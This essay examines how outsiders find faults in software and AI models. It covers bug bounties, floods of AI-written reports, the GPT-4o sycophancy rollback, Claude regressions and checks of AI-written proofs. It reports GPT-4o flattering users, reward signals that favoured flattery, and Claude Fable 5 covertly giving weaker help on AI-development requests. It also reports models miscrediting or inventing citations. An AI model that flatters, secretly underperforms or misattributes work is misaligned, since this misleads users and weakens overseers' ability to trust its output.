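Paying outsiders to find faults can be cheap. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of the Chrome and Firefox bounties. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome reports, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox reports. These reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities that Chrome patched and announced in that time, and 24% of Firefox's.

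SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that rewards came to $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox. One developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day. Google paid outsiders for 371 faults found in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive employee found 263. Outsiders therefore found more faults than Google's best employee, for about the cost of one employee. This comparison somewhat understates the bounty's cost because it leaves out the time staff spent reading the reports. The result also depends on the product, as Finifter and colleagues expect bounties to work better for high-profile software such as Chrome and Firefox.

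Successful hunters most commonly earned one reward. A company can use a bounty to pay for a single good idea from someone it would never have hired, and it pays nothing for most failed searches.

Higher rewards bring more finds, but mainly of the kind the company pays extra for. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for vulnerabilities in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the rewards for its least sensitive services unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that the total number of genuine vulnerabilities found then rose by about 13 a month, or roughly a third. In the most sensitive services the number rose tenfold, from one every three months to more than three a month. There was no significant rise in two other Google bounty programs that hadn't changed their rewards.

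They summarise the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in finds divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. Overall it was 0.21, so doubling the reward would bring about 20% more finds. It was 7.2 for the most sensitive services, but there were so few cases that the plausible range is 2.2 to 32. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud services that October, which may have drawn some of the extra attention.

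The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were very productive. Experienced hunters shifted their effort toward the faults that now paid best. This is useful if the company already knows which faults matter most, but otherwise the rewards draw hunters away from the faults it has overlooked.

A bounty normally pays only the first person to report a fault, so a hunter who spends a month on a duplicate earns nothing. This encourages people to report early and to keep promising leads from each other. Companies also want proof they can check quickly, which favours faults that a hunter can demonstrate with a short script. Because severe faults earn more, hunters have a reason to exaggerate how severe their findings are. The lead developer of curl writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) that it is basically unheard of for a reporter to understate a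 problem.

### The flood of AI-written reports

A bug bounty takes little effort to run as long as most people who send reports have done some work first. Generative AI made it easy to write a professional-looking report about a fault that doesn't exist, and a maintainer still had to check it.

The curl bug bounty was an early target of worthless AI-generated reports. Between 2019 and mid-2025, it paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). In the first half of 2025, about 20% of submissions were worthless AI output and only about 5%, or one in 20, were genuine vulnerabilities. LWN, a news site for Linux and open-source developers, describes three measures the team tried. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. The team also banned some reporters, but they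 could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

After curl ended its bounty, it received more reports and their quality improved. By April 2026 they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% were genuine vulnerabilities, as high a share as before the flood. Stenberg thought almost all the reporters were using AI. Developers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and other projects told him they saw the same trend. It's hard to say how much ending the bounty contributed to these changes, because AI models were improving over the same months. But the volume shows that many people will report faults to a well-known project without being paid.

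Good reports were more work for the maintainers than bad ones. In mid-2025 curl received about two reports a week, 5% of them genuine, or one vulnerability every ten weeks. By May 2026 it was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. If 15% were genuine, as in April, that is about one vulnerability a week, and each needs a patch, an announcement and a new release. In October the team published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release. Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026 describes a stretch of several days with about ten new reports a day.

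Since 26 October curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the faults. He accepts the risk because his team can no longer keep up in private and over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity.

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting vulnerability reports under its bug bounty programme for open-source code (Krčmář, *Google zastavil program odměn za nalezení chyb v open-source projektech*). Markovic attributes the decision to a surge of invalid, AI-generated reports that overwhelmed the reviewers (*AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google had complained in March about reports of hallucinated and trivial bugs (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, 2026). Garland notes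 that the main danger for security is that genuine vulnerabilities become harder to pick out (*Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, 2026).

Google may have received so many more worthless reports than curl because it still paid bounties and curl no longer did, but two cases are too few to settle it. Google paid outsiders a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* says that in the same round of changes, the company asked for concise reports containing little more than a reproducer, a file or script that makes the fault appear.

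GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its bounty open but split it into a public tier and a new invitation-only tier. From 27 July 2026 it cut public rewards by at least half, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical vulnerability that had earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more now earns $10,000 in the public tier, while hunters in the invitation-only tier can get at least $30,000. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub advises hunters that one well-researched finding is worth more than ten speculative ones.

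Rules like these save reviewers' time, but they could shut out the outsider with one good find, who was the typical prizewinner in the Chrome and Firefox bounties. GitHub partly allows for this by letting hunters without an established record make up to four submissions to show what they can do (GitHub, 2026).

### When finding outruns fixing

For Heartbleed and Log4Shell, almost all of the delay came before anyone reported the fault. AI has shortened that delay, and many known faults now sit in a queue.

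The largest public record of such a queue comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also reports some vulnerabilities to open-source projects itself and tracks them in a public ledger. VulnCheck, a security company, has reviewed the ledger several times. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) presents its September review, and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) presents its November review, which Poireault (2026) covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

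| Anthropic's finds | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In two months, the number of finds grew by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. VulnCheck divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 finds, which gives a fix rate of less than 0.6%. That makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because it counts faults that nobody has told them about. Of the 5,083 finds that were either fixed or waiting with a maintainer, about 4% were fixed. More than half of those waiting had been sent to a maintainer since September, so some maintainers had had little time to fix them.

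The ledger may also miss fixes. Anthropic published it on 22 May and didn't update it until about the start of September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's and accepts some of VulnCheck's criticism, but points out that the ledger covers only open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a fault in its own products and quietly patches it, the ledger doesn't show it. The true number of fixes is therefore higher than 217, though nobody outside can say by how much. Even so, volunteers do have a backlog of reports.

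The maintainers of curl had signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's AI searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. On 5 November they received 45 reports at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report suggested a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described.

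Of these reports, 11% identified a vulnerability, as they claimed to, but 91% identified a real bug of some kind. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Most of the reports described theoretical problems that no user had ever run into, but someone still had to read each long report and usually write the fix. Two weeks later the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, but Stenberg was wondering whether to leave the scheme if the finds stayed so trivial.

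But he couldn't dismiss AI reports altogether. According to his newsletter of 14 November 2026, he had joined because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity vulnerability in curl. A team that ignores the queue may miss the next serious fault, and attackers can search the same code with similar tools.

### From software faults to model errors

AI companies that want outsiders to check their models can expect some of the same patterns seen in bug bounties. People with different backgrounds will find different errors, so a hundred specialists from many fields should be more useful than a hundred from one. Many reports will probably arrive in the first weeks after a release, so the company will most need people to read them then. If it pays for reports, it will get more of the kind it pays for, and many will be written by AI.

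A reported fault is harder to check in a model than in a program. A maintainer of curl can run the bounty hunter's script, see the fault, apply the patch and run the script again. But if a model answers a question wrongly 1% of the time, the company must ask the question about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Testing the repair is just as slow, because if the repair had done nothing, there would still be a 5% chance of getting 300 good answers in a row.

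Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software. Programmers fixed Heartbleed by adding a few lines of code that check the stated length of a message. A model's answers come from billions of numbers set during training, and usually no single number is responsible for a wrong date or a bad translation. Retraining the model to correct one answer can change others. Engineers can still trace and patch faults in the ordinary software around a model, like those behind the Claude Code complaints.

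Duplicate reports are also harder to identify for AI models than for ordinary software. Two reports about curl describe the same fault if one patch fixes both, and the first reporter gets the credit. When two users each get bad advice about a drug, the company often can't tell whether they found the same weakness, so it has no clear rule for whom to pay. It may not even be able to tell whether the advice was bad, because a pharmacist or doctor has to judge a complaint about a dose, whereas a script can prove that an attacker can get into a server.

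## How quickly do users notice that a model has got worse?

Companies often change a model, or the product around it, without giving it a new name. In one case at OpenAI and two at Anthropic, users noticed regressions that the company's own tests had missed. Each time, the company later published the dates and causes of the changes.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it. By Friday a user had complained on X that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that day and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025).

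By Sunday the problem was clear to the company, and Altman acknowledged it in a post. OpenAI says that late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The detection delay was therefore about a day, and the correction delay was about four days.

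Users may actually have taken longer to notice, because some of the flattery probably dated from before 24 April. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that the complaint said "lately" and that Altman blamed the last couple of updates.

Still, flattery is one of the easiest faults for the public to catch. Recognising it takes no special knowledge, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Live Science describes a Reddit screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of a user for deciding to come off their medication. In another exchange, it seemed to reassure someone who had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats.

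OpenAI's release tests were poorly suited to catching sycophancy. The offline tests scored the model's answers to prepared questions for qualities such as mathematical skill, but not for sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and habits with those of other users. A comment quoted by Fortune suggests why that group liked the update: people probably prefer a flattering answer when they compare two side by side, but they hate flattery when it is everywhere.

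OpenAI hadn't asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company later said it was wrong to trust the good numbers over the testers' vague unease.

Users' ratings could make the model more flattering because OpenAI used them in training. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes answers, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The score combines several signals, which for this update included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

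Adding a popularity signal to training can change which answer scores higher. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an honest answer gets 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If quality makes up 80% of the total score and popularity the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If quality makes up only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

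OpenAI's early assessment is that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. If the assessment is right, counting thumbs-up clicks was a particularly poor way to detect this regression, because users were rewarding individual sycophantic answers even though they disliked sycophancy as a general habit. OpenAI understood the problem only after users complained in words.

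### Claude, August to September 2025

The next case involved three faults in the computers and software that run Anthropic's finished models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the first to 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to the model.

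Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of answers normally disappoint users and that 20% of misrouted answers do. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then raise the overall share of disappointing answers from 5% to 5.12%, an increase that would be very hard to detect from complaints.

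The faulty answers were also unevenly spread. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so one user could get a long run of bad answers while a colleague got none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, but on Google's cloud service the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. One programmer who used Claude through Google wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that they had never noticed any decline, and both this report and other users' complaints could have been accurate.

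Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. It was easy to recognise because it put Thai or Chinese characters in a few English answers.

The other was much harder to diagnose. A model writes by calculating the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then choosing among the likely ones. Anthropic's software used a fast, approximate method to find the likely ones, and a bug sometimes made it drop the most probable option. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug's appearance depended on unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was running, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

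On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the misrouting much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. In the invented example, that would raise the share of disappointing answers to 7.4%. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to match online complaints with recent changes to its systems and did not immediately see the connection.

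Anthropic started investigating in late August because complaints were becoming more frequent and persistent. It removed the setting behind the stray characters on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, although the routing fix took until 18 September to reach every service. The company described the faults publicly on 8 September, nearly five weeks after the first one began. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified all the causes by 12 September. One developer titled a response *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025).

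Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a coding assistant that writes a faulty line may see the error message and correct it, so it still passes the test, even though a user would have to wait for the correction.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback (passages quoted in Willison, 2025). This protection is reasonable, but when someone complains on Reddit without using the feedback button, the engineers learn of a problem without getting an example to examine.

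Outside programmers thought better engineering would have helped. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. He objected that Anthropic's main remedy was to rely more on tests of the model's overall quality, the kind that had just failed to catch the bugs.

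### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another explanation, this time for the decline in its coding assistant. The three changes behind it overlapped only in part:

| Change to Claude Code | Dates | Days | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Less intelligent work |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
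| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

Reasoning is the working text that a model produces before it acts or answers. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer, and at high effort Claude Code sometimes seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made it only slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic lowered the default to medium and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the effort setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. After more complaints, the company restored the higher default.

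The second change was meant to save time and money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later step, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The deletions also made the system reprocess text that it would otherwise have stored. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Those users had no obvious reason to connect the two problems.

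Anthropic needed more than a week to find this bug. Many employees used a feature-testing version of Claude Code instead of the public one, and an internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce. A change to how the product displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried versions meant for the public. The faulty code had passed human review, automated review and several sets of software tests.

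The company called idle sessions a corner case, and its developers rarely tested them. But Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had 11 of them open when he read the explanation, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models, with enough of the surrounding program for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. But Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, six days after the fix.

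The third change was an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between operations and, in most cases, 100 words in its final reply. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic discovered the harm while investigating the earlier complaints, by removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop. The change lasted only four days mainly because the company was already looking for faults, so its quick reversal is weak evidence that users can detect a small regression that fast.

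On 23 April Anthropic published its findings and thanked the users who had sent feedback or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, was glad to have an explanation but called the month's wait "crummy" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

### Stella Laurenzo's analysis

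Some users measured the decline themselves. The best-known analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* says she posted it on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic's explanation. The full text is also available as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote the report using the logs of the programmer who posts as benvanik.

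The logs covered four software projects between 30 January and 1 April. They filled 6,852 session files and recorded 234,760 tool calls, the operations in which Claude reads a file, edits one or runs a command. The analysis counted how many files Claude read for each edit, how often it edited a file it had not recently read, and how often the user interrupted it:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
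|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The report also estimated how much Claude was reasoning. By mid-March the logs no longer contained the reasoning text, but each block of reasoning still had a signature, a string of characters attached to it. In 7,146 older blocks that had both the text and a signature, the length of the signature correlated closely with the length of the reasoning (0.971). From the signatures, the report estimated that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

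Finally, a script searched Claude's output for phrases such as "good stopping point" and made Claude continue when it stopped early. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But the programmer had added each phrase after a specific incident, so the script was built around the faults of March and was bound to find more of them then than in January.

A bigger weakness is that the work changed along with the tool. In February the programmer ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project. In early March the programmer ran five to ten or more at once, across ten projects. Hacker News commenters asked whether so much machine-written code had simply made the projects harder to work on. The early period also had far fewer edits, about 1,160 compared with roughly 14,900 in the last period. The first figure is inferred from the period's 72 edits to unread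 files, which were 6.2% of its total.

The timing doesn't fully match Anthropic's explanation either. The number of files read per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes Anthropic gave as causes. In mid-March it reached 1.7. InfoQ judges that the symptoms in the report closely match those causes, and they may explain the later part of the decline, but something else must explain the earlier and larger part.

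Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, identified adaptive thinking as one possible cause. This feature, which Anthropic had introduced on 9 February, lets the model decide how much to reason instead of giving it a fixed allowance. In his first reply, Cherny defended it as generally better. He later read five sessions that another user had submitted, all with effort set to high. Posting as bcherny, he reported that Claude had invented facts at the steps where it had done no reasoning, while the steps with deep reasoning were correct. He said the team was investigating and suggested turning adaptive thinking off in the meantime. The same user tried this and still got poor results. Anthropic's list of three causes did not include adaptive thinking, so whether it contributed remains unresolved.

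Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a tracker that MarginLab, another outside group, set up after the 2025 faults. It runs the latest version of Claude Code every day on a fixed set of programming tasks. On 6 April, when two of Anthropic's three changes were in force, Hacker News readers pointed out that the tracker showed normal performance.

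The tracker ran too few tasks to show reliably whether Claude had got worse. It ran about 50 a day, and its developer conceded on Hacker News that the daily margins of error were quite large. If Claude solves about half the tasks, the 95% margin is roughly plus or minus 14 percentage points for one day and 5 points for a week. A 3-point drop would be within either margin. A test that starts every task in a new session would also never trigger the bug that affected idle sessions.

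### Days for one fault, weeks for several

In each case users complained soon after the first change, and most of the delay came afterward:

| | GPT-4o | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change | 24 April | 5 August | 4 March |
| First reports | By 25 April | Early August | Early March |
| Company publicly accepts there was a fault | 25 April | 8 September | 23 April |
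| Company identifies causes | 2 May (provisional) | By 12 September | By 20 April |
| Last fix complete | 29 April | 18 September | 20 April |
| Days from first change to last fix | 5 | 44 | 47 |

OpenAI had one sudden change that reached everyone and anyone could recognise. It could fix the problem by restoring the previous version, even before it understood the cause. Anthropic's faults affected only part of the traffic and produced different symptoms, so there was no single change to undo.

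Overlapping faults also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. After Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on 7 April, the assistant still forgot things in sessions that had been idle. The company fixed that bug on 10 April, but on 16 April the instruction to write shorter messages made the assistant's code worse again, so a user could reasonably conclude that the company had fixed nothing.

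Users were slower to notice than the dates of the first reports suggest, because some users of every popular model are complaining at any given time. The same problem affected the 2023 dispute over whether ChatGPT had declined. A complaint from early August 2025 might have come from someone whose request was among the 0.8% that were misrouted, or from someone who got poor answers from a working model. Complaints clearly jumped on 29 August, which was 24 days after the fault began but the same day it became large.

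These cases are also a biased sample, because we have their timelines only because the companies investigated and published what they found. If a regression affects few people and the company never confirms it, nobody can work out how long it lasted. The typical small regression may well go unnoticed for longer than any of these did.

### Right about the symptom, wrong about the cause

Many users who noticed that Claude had got worse believed that Anthropic was short of computing power and was secretly giving them a weaker model at busy times. Anthropic denied this in 2025, saying that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a similar denial in 2026, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026).

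The suspicion had some basis. In spring 2026 Anthropic had suffered repeated outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours. It told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. OpenAI's revenue chief also wrote in a leaked memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, although a rival has an interest in saying so.

Laurenzo's report allows a rare test of the claim that Anthropic was rationing Claude's reasoning during American office hours, because it compares the estimated length of that reasoning at different hours. If the claim were true, reasoning should have been shorter during office hours, but after 8 March it was 17.7% shorter outside them.

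The report still concluded that Anthropic was rationing, because the hourly figures had become more uneven. The highest hourly median was now 8.8 times the lowest, up from 2.6 times. But the highest figure came from only 13 blocks of reasoning, recorded at around 1 a.m. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the ratio falls back to 2.6. Posting on Hacker News as noxa, the report's author claimed that Claude was running at about a tenth of its former reasoning depth, but the report's own estimates put it at a little over a quarter.

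The author also treated the disappearance of the reasoning text as part of a cover-up. Cherny replied that the change only hid the text and didn't affect how much Claude reasoned. The timing is consistent with his account, since the estimated reasoning had fallen by two thirds before the text began to disappear in March. But the timing doesn't rule out the author's theory that Anthropic hid the text to conceal an earlier cut.

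The critics have a stronger point about Anthropic's motives. Each of the three 2026 changes was meant to make Claude Code use less reasoning, less stored text or fewer words. Anthropic says it wanted to spare users long waits and help their usage limits last longer. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspects that the company wanted to cut its own costs and used "latency" as an excuse. Both motives could have applied, and outsiders can't separate them by studying the model's answers. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic deliberately reduced the default effort, but they have not shown that it secretly varied quality with demand.

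Anthropic's first response was also unreliable. Nolan reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users felt "gaslit". It later confirmed that their complaints had a real basis. Users who are told that a real problem is imaginary have less reason to believe the next explanation, even if it is correct.

Companies sometimes weaken a model on purpose. In June 2026 users discovered that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could identify requests related to developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Willison (2026) notes that the policy was easy to miss in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a new model. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic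 apologised and said it would make the limits visible. The outcry centred on the written policy, in which the company stated that the limit was intentional. The people complaining about Claude Code had no such statement to cite.

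## What do specialists find when an AI company publishes its model's results?

AI companies publish proofs, programs and other work by their models to show how capable the models are. Mathematics gives the clearest record of how outsiders respond, because the claims are public and specialists can usually settle whether a proof is right. In each of the five cases below, outsiders found a mistake within a week. In three of them, the model's work was sound, and the mistake was in how the company described it or whom it credited.

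| Claim | Who found the mistake | How soon | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open problems (OpenAI, October 2025) | The mathematician who keeps the list of problems | Almost at once | Company's description |
| A proof for the First Proof challenge (OpenAI, February 2026) | The organisers and other mathematicians | Within six days | Proof |
| A new limit on how tightly balls can be packed (OpenAI, August 2026) | A mathematician whose argument it used | Within six days | Credit |
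| A group that is not "sofic" (OpenAI, August 2026) | Specialists in group theory | Within six days | Company's description |
| Programs up to 100 times faster (Sakana AI, February 2025) | Programmers on X | About a day | Company's test of the programs |

All five claims attracted a lot of attention, so mistakes in less prominent ones probably last longer.

### Ten "unsolved" problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, some with cash prizes attached. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to track them. By August 2025 he had catalogued nearly 1,000, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Bloom marks a problem "open" if he doesn't know of a solution, so somebody may have solved it in a paper he hasn't seen.

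eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how a correct statement about these problems became a false one. On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search". It had "solved" problem 339 by noticing that someone else had done so 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open", which was accurate for readers who knew what Bloom meant by "open". Finally Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

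Bloom replied right away, according to The Decoder. He called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found existing papers that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

The claim depended on a label that Bloom had written himself, so he didn't need to check any proofs. He was almost certain to spot the error, and he had an obvious reason to report it.

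Checking that a result is new is hard even for people with no commercial interest in it. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-written proof of problem 333 on Bloom's website. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. By 4 January, he and a friend had an AI solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one.

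### First Proof

A group of 11 mathematicians tried to avoid such confusion by setting problems whose answers nobody had published. Their challenge, First Proof, consisted of ten lemmas, or minor theorems, from the members' own unreleased papers. They released the problems on 5 February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted until 14 February.

The answers were not completely secret. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that a proof nearly identical to the answer to problem 9 already existed. An archived copy of one organiser's website also contained a sketch of the answer to problem 1, but the models the group tested still failed to complete it.

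OpenAI gave the problems to an unreleased model and posted the model's attempts at all ten on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of them had a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. His list, quoted in The Sociable, included problem 2. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. On 20 February, OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it now believed its answer to problem 2 was wrong. It credited the organisers' official commentary and "further community analysis" but didn't name the person who found the error.

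The experts OpenAI had consulted evidently didn't catch the error. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), two mathematicians explain why such errors are easy to miss. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, says that some are mistakes nobody who understood the vocabulary would make. When a person writes a fluent paper, a referee can usually trust the routine steps, but doing the same with a model's proof is risky.

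By March, five of OpenAI's answers and about six of Google's appeared to be right, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Litt thought the models had together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

Outsiders could not check how much humans had helped the model, because the proofs did not show it. First Proof's rules barred mathematical help from people. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented on them, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems.

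### Thirty referees for 39 answers

For the second batch of problems, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 mathematicians to grade the results. These referees were not strictly an expert crowd, because the organisers assigned and paid for the grading, but their work shows what specialists can find when someone makes sure they check.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses" built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls publicly available models many times, for example to have one criticise another's work. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They saw each answer under a random animal name, and at least two of them graded it. An answer with an error could still pass with "minor revisions" if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the error without anyone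 needing to check the correction.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 answers passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil gave no answer to one problem because of a technical fault, and the Princeton team reported faults that had corrupted parts of its run. One of the best answers was ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about random processes. All three referees rated it essentially flawless, and it took a different route from the human proof.

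Several of the errors looked like good scholarship. Larry Guth of MIT had set a problem in geometry, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered it in a few easy steps from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. In its answer to the problem about random processes, ChatGPT cited a result as true everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which in mathematics allows negligible exceptions. The difficulty lay in those exceptions, and the organisers note that a non-expert would have struggled to find the error.

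The referees also flagged missing or incorrect references in more than half of the answers. Richard Schwartz of Brown University wrote a problem that three systems solved correctly by adapting his published proof of a similar theorem. Two of them even reused the letters he had chosen as labels, and neither cited him. One referee, evidently Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking" that an answer cited older papers on the subject but not his.

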